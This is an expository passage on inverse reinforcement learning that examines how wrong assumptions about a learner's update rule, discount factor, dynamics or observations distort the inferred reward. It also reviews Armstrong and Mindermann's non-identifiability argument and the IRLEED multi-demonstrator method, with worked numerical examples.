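**r(s,a) + shaping = α ln[ π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s) ] + αγ E[ KL(s') − H(s') ],**

where KL(s') again compares the old policy with the new one, and H(s') is the entropy of the old policy at the next state. If the Q-values count only the reward, the H term drops out.

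### Why a uniform start hides the error

A uniform policy has log-odds of zero, so the observer can't mistake an existing preference for a reward. The cautious update and the soft improvement then produce the same π₂, and the soft inversion is correct for both. Testing only the first improvement from a uniform policy therefore can't distinguish the two rules.

The error appears at the next update. Suppose the new driver starts at random but updates cautiously, with an entropy bonus and α = 1. The first update is the same as before and makes the driver favour the ring road. The second evaluation rates the back streets higher, but the driver still takes the ring road 58% of the time because the earlier shift towards it persists. Soft inversion of this second update gives the ring road a 0.29-minute advantage over the back streets with a right turn, when it is actually a minute worse. The formula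 with the log-ratio correctly gives the one-minute disadvantage.

A second update can also show that the observer has the wrong model. In the two-action example, a soft learner would reach its final policy in one step, so the observer predicts no further change. But the cautious learner's policy changes again at the second update, after which it takes the better action 65% of the time.

### What this means for PPO

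PPO stays close to its previous policy, so its updates are more like the cautious rule than like soft improvement. Suppose an update can raise an action's probability by at most a fifth. From the same start, the better action goes from 20% to 24%. Soft inversion puts the worse action ahead by 1.15. The log-ratio correctly puts the better action ahead, but the limit on the step determines the size of the gap, 0.23.

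Soft inversion still did well on three of the four robot tasks in Jacq and colleagues' experiments, where the learners used PPO. A possible reason is that a cautious learner's log-odds are its starting log-odds plus everything it has learned since. If it started without strong preferences, its current policy mostly reflects the reward, so soft inversion gets the reward's direction right, although the scale of the estimate grows with each update. Treating five PPO updates as one improvement, as Jacq and colleagues did for Ant and Hopper, also helps, because a longer step leaves less of the old policy in the new one.

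If this explanation is right, the method should fail for a learner whose initial policy already favours bad actions. One could test this by training a PPO agent on one reward, switching it to another, and showing the observer only the updates after the switch. The existing experiments with mismatched learners don't include such a case.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate study the general question for finished policies in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They treat the observer's model as a function from rewards to policies. The agent produces its policy with one function, and the observer looks for a reward that gives the same policy under a different function. The observer's model is robust to the mismatch if the recovered reward is always equivalent to the true one.

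They count two rewards as equivalent under a weaker standard if both have the same optimal policies, and under a stricter one if both give the same ranking of all policies. The table compares three models: an agent that is exactly optimal, a Boltzmann agent that chooses by a softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-values, and the maximum-entropy agent used in most of the preceding sections.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
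| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | wrong temperature |
| Maximum entropy | wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | wrong temperature |

The maximum-entropy model is less robust than the Boltzmann model to errors about the agent, because a maximum-entropy agent also values having many options later, so the action it takes most often isn't always the one that leads to the most reward. Suppose a left door gives a reward of 0 and ends the game, while a right door gives 1 and leads to a room with ten buttons that all give 0. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 takes the right door 73% of the time. An observer who interprets this behaviour using the maximum-entropy model, with the same temperature and γ = 1, assumes the agent values the choice of ten buttons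 at ln 10 = 2.30, and so concludes that the right door gives 1.30 less than the left. The observer therefore gets the order of the two rewards wrong, even though both models are softmax models with the same temperature.

The same reasoning extends to one soft improvement from a known policy. Apart from shifts of reward between next states, the only changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies are shaping and positive scaling. Shaping has no effect on the improvement, and scaling has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a wrong temperature is the only mistake about the learner that preserves the ranking for every true reward.

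### How much small errors matter

The 2022 paper classifies rewards only as equivalent or not. In it, Skalse and Abate guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct preferences, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not always true.

The distance between two rewards is measured after removing shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Ordinary distance would be misleading because a very small reward and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

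If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the reward can be 0.5 or more. For example, suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through a stopover, and its reward is changed by adding 90 for travelling to the stopover and subtracting 100 for travelling on to the goal. At γ = 0.90 the two changes cancel, so an observer who assumes that value can't tell the new reward from the old one. At γ = 0.91 they lower the value of going through the stopover by 1, which reverses any preference for that route smaller than 1. Changes ten times as large lower it by 10.

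A similar result holds for the dynamics when the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate compare two grids. In the first, every step goes where the agent intends. In the second, which is slippery, a step to the right may also drift diagonally up or down. Two reward functions can both average 1 for the action "right" in the slippery grid, even though one rewards straight steps to the right and the other penalises them. An observer who watches an agent in the slippery grid can't tell these reward functions apart, but they lead to opposite behaviour in the first grid. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out this ambiguity, but errors in the dynamics still stop shaping from cancelling.

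They also prove that no continuous model is safe against small errors in the observed policy. Two opposite rewards can lead to nearly identical policies, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't prevent this, because most of a reward's size can come from shaping.

These are worst-case results, and an observer can often be more wrong about the agent without harm. In the new driver's first improvement, the true γ is 1, but the soft inversion ranks the routes correctly for any assumed γ above about 0.57. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance could soften their results, provided the true reward isn't one of them. In their longer synthesis, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

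### What the agent saw

The observer can also be wrong about what information the agent had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies records that omit something the decision-maker could see. Suppose half of all patients have a certain symptom, and a doctor gives a drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. If the record omits the symptom, the doctor seems to choose at random. The observer infers that the doctor is indifferent, but the doctor's log-odds of giving the drug are 2.2 for patients with the symptom and −2.2 for those without it.

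Benac and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates how much missing information could have influenced a set of decisions. They tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive care records.

### Preferences and irrationality

All these results assume the observer has chosen a particular model of the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't learn this model from behaviour alone.

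An agent can be described by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. A driver who takes the 19-minute route every day may want short trips and plan well, want long trips and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit.

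Observing the agent in suitable further environments removes the ambiguity left by shaping, but it may not remove the ambiguity about how the agent chooses its actions. For example, a driver who wants long trips but always chooses the worst route for that goal will take the shortest route in every town, just as a driver who wants short trips and chooses the best route would.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann's setting covers policies that depend on the whole history, so the planner can be a learning rule. In the two-action example, an agent with rewards of −1 and 0 that shifts towards whatever it likes less goes through exactly the same policies as the cautious learner. Calling the change an improvement already assumes something about the planner. The soft inversion makes this assumption when it takes α to be positive, since a negative α would reverse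 every recovered preference. The observer therefore has to assume the sign of the temperature, though getting its size wrong does little harm.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more lines of code give any of these explanations:

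- The agent has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces this policy.
- The agent receives 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent receives −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation. The true explanation can't be much shorter than these, and reversing the signs of both its reward and its planner adds almost nothing to its length. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

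They also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the three above, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. But the sign reversal alone is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true explanation.

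Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about agents that act without knowing the reward. Whatever policy such an agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, an agent that picks each action with equal probability can lose 1 out of a possible 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set. The theorem doesn't show that such a set has to be large, and assuming that people usually get what they want in very easy choices would already rule out the reversed explanation.

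### Learning the model with added assumptions

One remedy is to build known biases into the observer's model of the agent. Skalse and Abate list work that does this for people who discount the future inconsistently or dislike risk. Another is to learn the agent's planner from data while assuming that it is close to noisily rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first attempt. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumes a policy that doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover people who are still learning.

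A third approach compares several demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call their method IRLEED. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is common to everyone and εᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses actions by

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp( βᵢ Qᵢ(s,a) ),

where Qᵢ is the soft Q-function for r + εᵢ and βᵢ is the demonstrator's precision. The method fits r, the biases and the precisions together by maximum likelihood. More precise demonstrators have more influence on the common reward.

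The likelihood can't separate r from the biases, because adding a function to r and subtracting it from every bias εᵢ leaves all the policies unchanged. In their larger experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, so the method attributes to r whatever the demonstrators have in common. If three equally precise demonstrators value an action at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, the penalty favours a common value of 1.0. But if all three overvalue the action by 0.5, the estimate of r includes that error.

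IRLEED assumes that precisions are never negative and that personal biases roughly cancel out. These are the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann call for, so IRLEED doesn't refute them.

When those assumptions hold, the method works well. Across 121 combinations of bias and precision in a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, policies trained on IRLEED's reward did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. But Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases at random with an average of zero, so the simulation satisfied the main assumption by design.

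They also compared it with IQ-Learn, which treats all demonstrations as coming from one expert. In the first two rows of the table, the demonstrators were both biased and imprecise, and a score of 1 matches the best demonstrator. The last two rows give game scores after training on a mixture of simulated expert play and recordings of human players.

| Task | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
| --- | --- | --- |
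| Cartpole | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Space Invaders | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human recordings to the expert data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, but hardly changed IQ-Learn's scores. This is good evidence that IRLEED can use imperfect data that would otherwise help little. It is weaker evidence about human irrationality, because the recordings also differed from the simulator in colour and timing.

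Outside the grid world, the experiments measured only how well the resulting policies performed. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED estimates the reward better than standard methods do.

An observer could apply the same idea to a learner by treating each batch as a separate demonstrator. The biases would then be much less likely to cancel, because a cautious learner's old behaviour carries over from one batch to the next.
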